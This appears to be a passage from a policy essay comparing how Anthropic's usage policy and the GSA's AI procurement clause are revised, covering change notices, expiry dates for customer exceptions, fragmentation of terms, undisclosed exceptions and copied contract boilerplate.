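Anthropic's last two usage policy revisions took effect about 15 and 14 months after the versions before them. The company announced the 2026 version 35 days before it took effect. This notice is fair to customers, but it delays the new terms by more than a month for every use they cover.

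A fixed timetable works well when new uses appear steadily, a few at a time, but new capabilities tend to create many at once. Suppose a launch opens ten new uses nine months before the next yearly revision. With the figures above, waiting would cost 10 × 9 = 90, so an extra revision costing 72 is worthwhile. If the launch comes one month before the revision, waiting costs only 10, so it is better to wait.

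A developer knows its launch dates, so it can have the new text ready by then. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent, but Anthropic added its section on computer attacks almost eleven months after it launched computer use. A review triggered by a launch misses the uses that customers later find for an existing model, which is a reason to keep the yearly revision as well.

### Comparison with the bond market

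GSA took 227 days to get from a first draft to a clause in force, and substantially rewrote the text twice in that time. Bond lawyers took nearly three years just to begin revising the pari passu clause.

GSA moved faster for several reasons. It wrote the text alone, so no one had to wait for competitors to act. It asked specific questions, set deadlines and held a public session where suppliers could say what would not work. The people who commented also expected that a bad clause would hurt them, unlike the bankers and officials who had issued the bonds.

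GSA had an easier task than bond issuers, however, because it was revising a draft that nobody had signed. The next time it changes the clause, some contracts will contain the current version, so GSA will share the issuers' worry about older text. It can offer every Schedule supplier the same amendment, as it planned to do in November to add the final clause, but suppliers have to accept the amendment.

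The pace of revision may also slow. The deviation stays in force indefinitely unless GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking, for which GSA has set no date. A regulation is harder to change than a deviation, so if GSA completes the rulemaking quickly, it will have fixed the text before learning much from using it.

### Notices and expiry dates

A change in the underlying model can leave a deployer unprepared even if its terms are up to date. The GSA clause therefore requires contractors to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias in a model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or reduces its accuracy. This duty has been in the clause since the March draft, which also asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one, so that officials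 could compare the two.

The immigration office might receive a notice that the new model ranks applications from one region lower than the old one did. Officials could then check recent rankings or stop using the system. A notice takes less work than rewriting the contract and goes to the people who rely on the model's behaviour.

The requirement is weakest in the supply chain, because a small contractor learns about a change only when the developer announces it or when its own product starts to behave differently. Seven days is enough time to forward an announcement, but it doesn't help if the developer adjusts a filter without telling anyone. The contractor must also judge materiality twice, because it has to report a "material change that materially increases" bias. An update that stops a model from refusing harmless medical questions could count as weakening a guardrail, even though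 the customer would welcome it.

The government may run its own automated tests on the system, so it doesn't have to rely on notices. The March draft let it keep those tests secret. The June draft required it to disclose the basis for its findings if it acted against a supplier over neutrality. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a supplier that knew the questions could train its system to answer them.

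An expiry date is stricter, because the term lapses unless someone renews it. Whoever wants to keep the term has to act, so expiry suits some terms better than others. If a developer forgot to renew a ban on building weapons, the result could be terrible. An exception for one customer is a better candidate, because the customer benefits from it and so has good reason to remember the date. To renew it, the customer has to describe what it is now doing with the model. Access tiers could work the same way, so that a researcher who qualified in 2026 would have to show in 2027 that the work was still the same.

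Renewal can also become a formality. If the customer sends back last year's description with a new date, the developer learns nothing from the review. Asking what has changed since the last application would make copying harder.

### Fragmentation

Separate terms give a deployer more texts to follow. A software company that used models from three developers and sold to hospitals, banks and landlords would have nine combinations of developer and sector to check. If each developer revised its policy once a year, on a different date, the company would have to recheck three combinations three times a year. A fourth developer would add three more combinations, and a federal customer would add a text that overrides some of the others.

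According to the law firm Alston & Bird, participants at the July listening session complained that GSA's proposal overrode standard commercial licences and might conflict with a law that favours buying ordinary commercial products. Their objection was reasonable on cost, since a supplier that has to maintain a special version of its product for one customer will charge for it or decline to sell. But a buyer as large as the federal government can also gain by departing from the commercial terms, because most of them favour the seller.

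Revised terms create work for their readers. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the changes, so each supplier had to find them or pay a law firm to do so. Anthropic publishes a summary with its updates, which is less work for its customers than each comparing the versions separately.

### Exceptions that outsiders cannot see

GSA wrote its clause in public, so anyone can compare the March draft with the later versions and read what Palantir or the Coalition said about them. But most of what is known about the terms Anthropic tailored for the military came out in a lawsuit.

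Private exceptions can be legitimate. A hospital may not want competitors to know what it is building, and a published description of relaxed safeguards could help an attacker. But private exceptions can also mislead regulators who rely on the public policy, as Klyman warned. A developer could publish the number of exceptions it has granted, the rule each one relaxes and the type of customer, without naming customers. An outsider would then know, for example, that six customers may use a model for surveillance that the policy forbids to others.

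The GSA clause has a smaller version of this problem. Its text is public, but it doesn't show which orders an officer has adjusted.

### New text that people copy

Tailored text can become boilerplate as soon as somebody else uses it. This could well happen to GSA's clause. Bradley points out that a memorandum from the White House budget office tells all agencies to adopt similar requirements, and an agency in a hurry may find it easier to copy GSA's text than to write its own. If it copied the data test into a contract for delivery robots, the contract would have good rules on records but almost none on collisions.

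Copying can also preserve a version that its author has abandoned. GSA's drafts included the "any lawful Government purpose" licence only from March to June, but law firms quoted it and the draft is still online. An official may use it as a model without noticing that GSA withdrew it. A version number and a link to the current text would reduce that risk with almost no effort.

The final clause still refers to the "unbiased AI principles" that GSA listed in earlier drafts and then cut. Contractors must provide, on request, documents and testing methods that relate to those principles. The executive order defines the principles, but if it is withdrawn and the clause is not updated, contractors will have to prove that they test for principles that are no longer in force.
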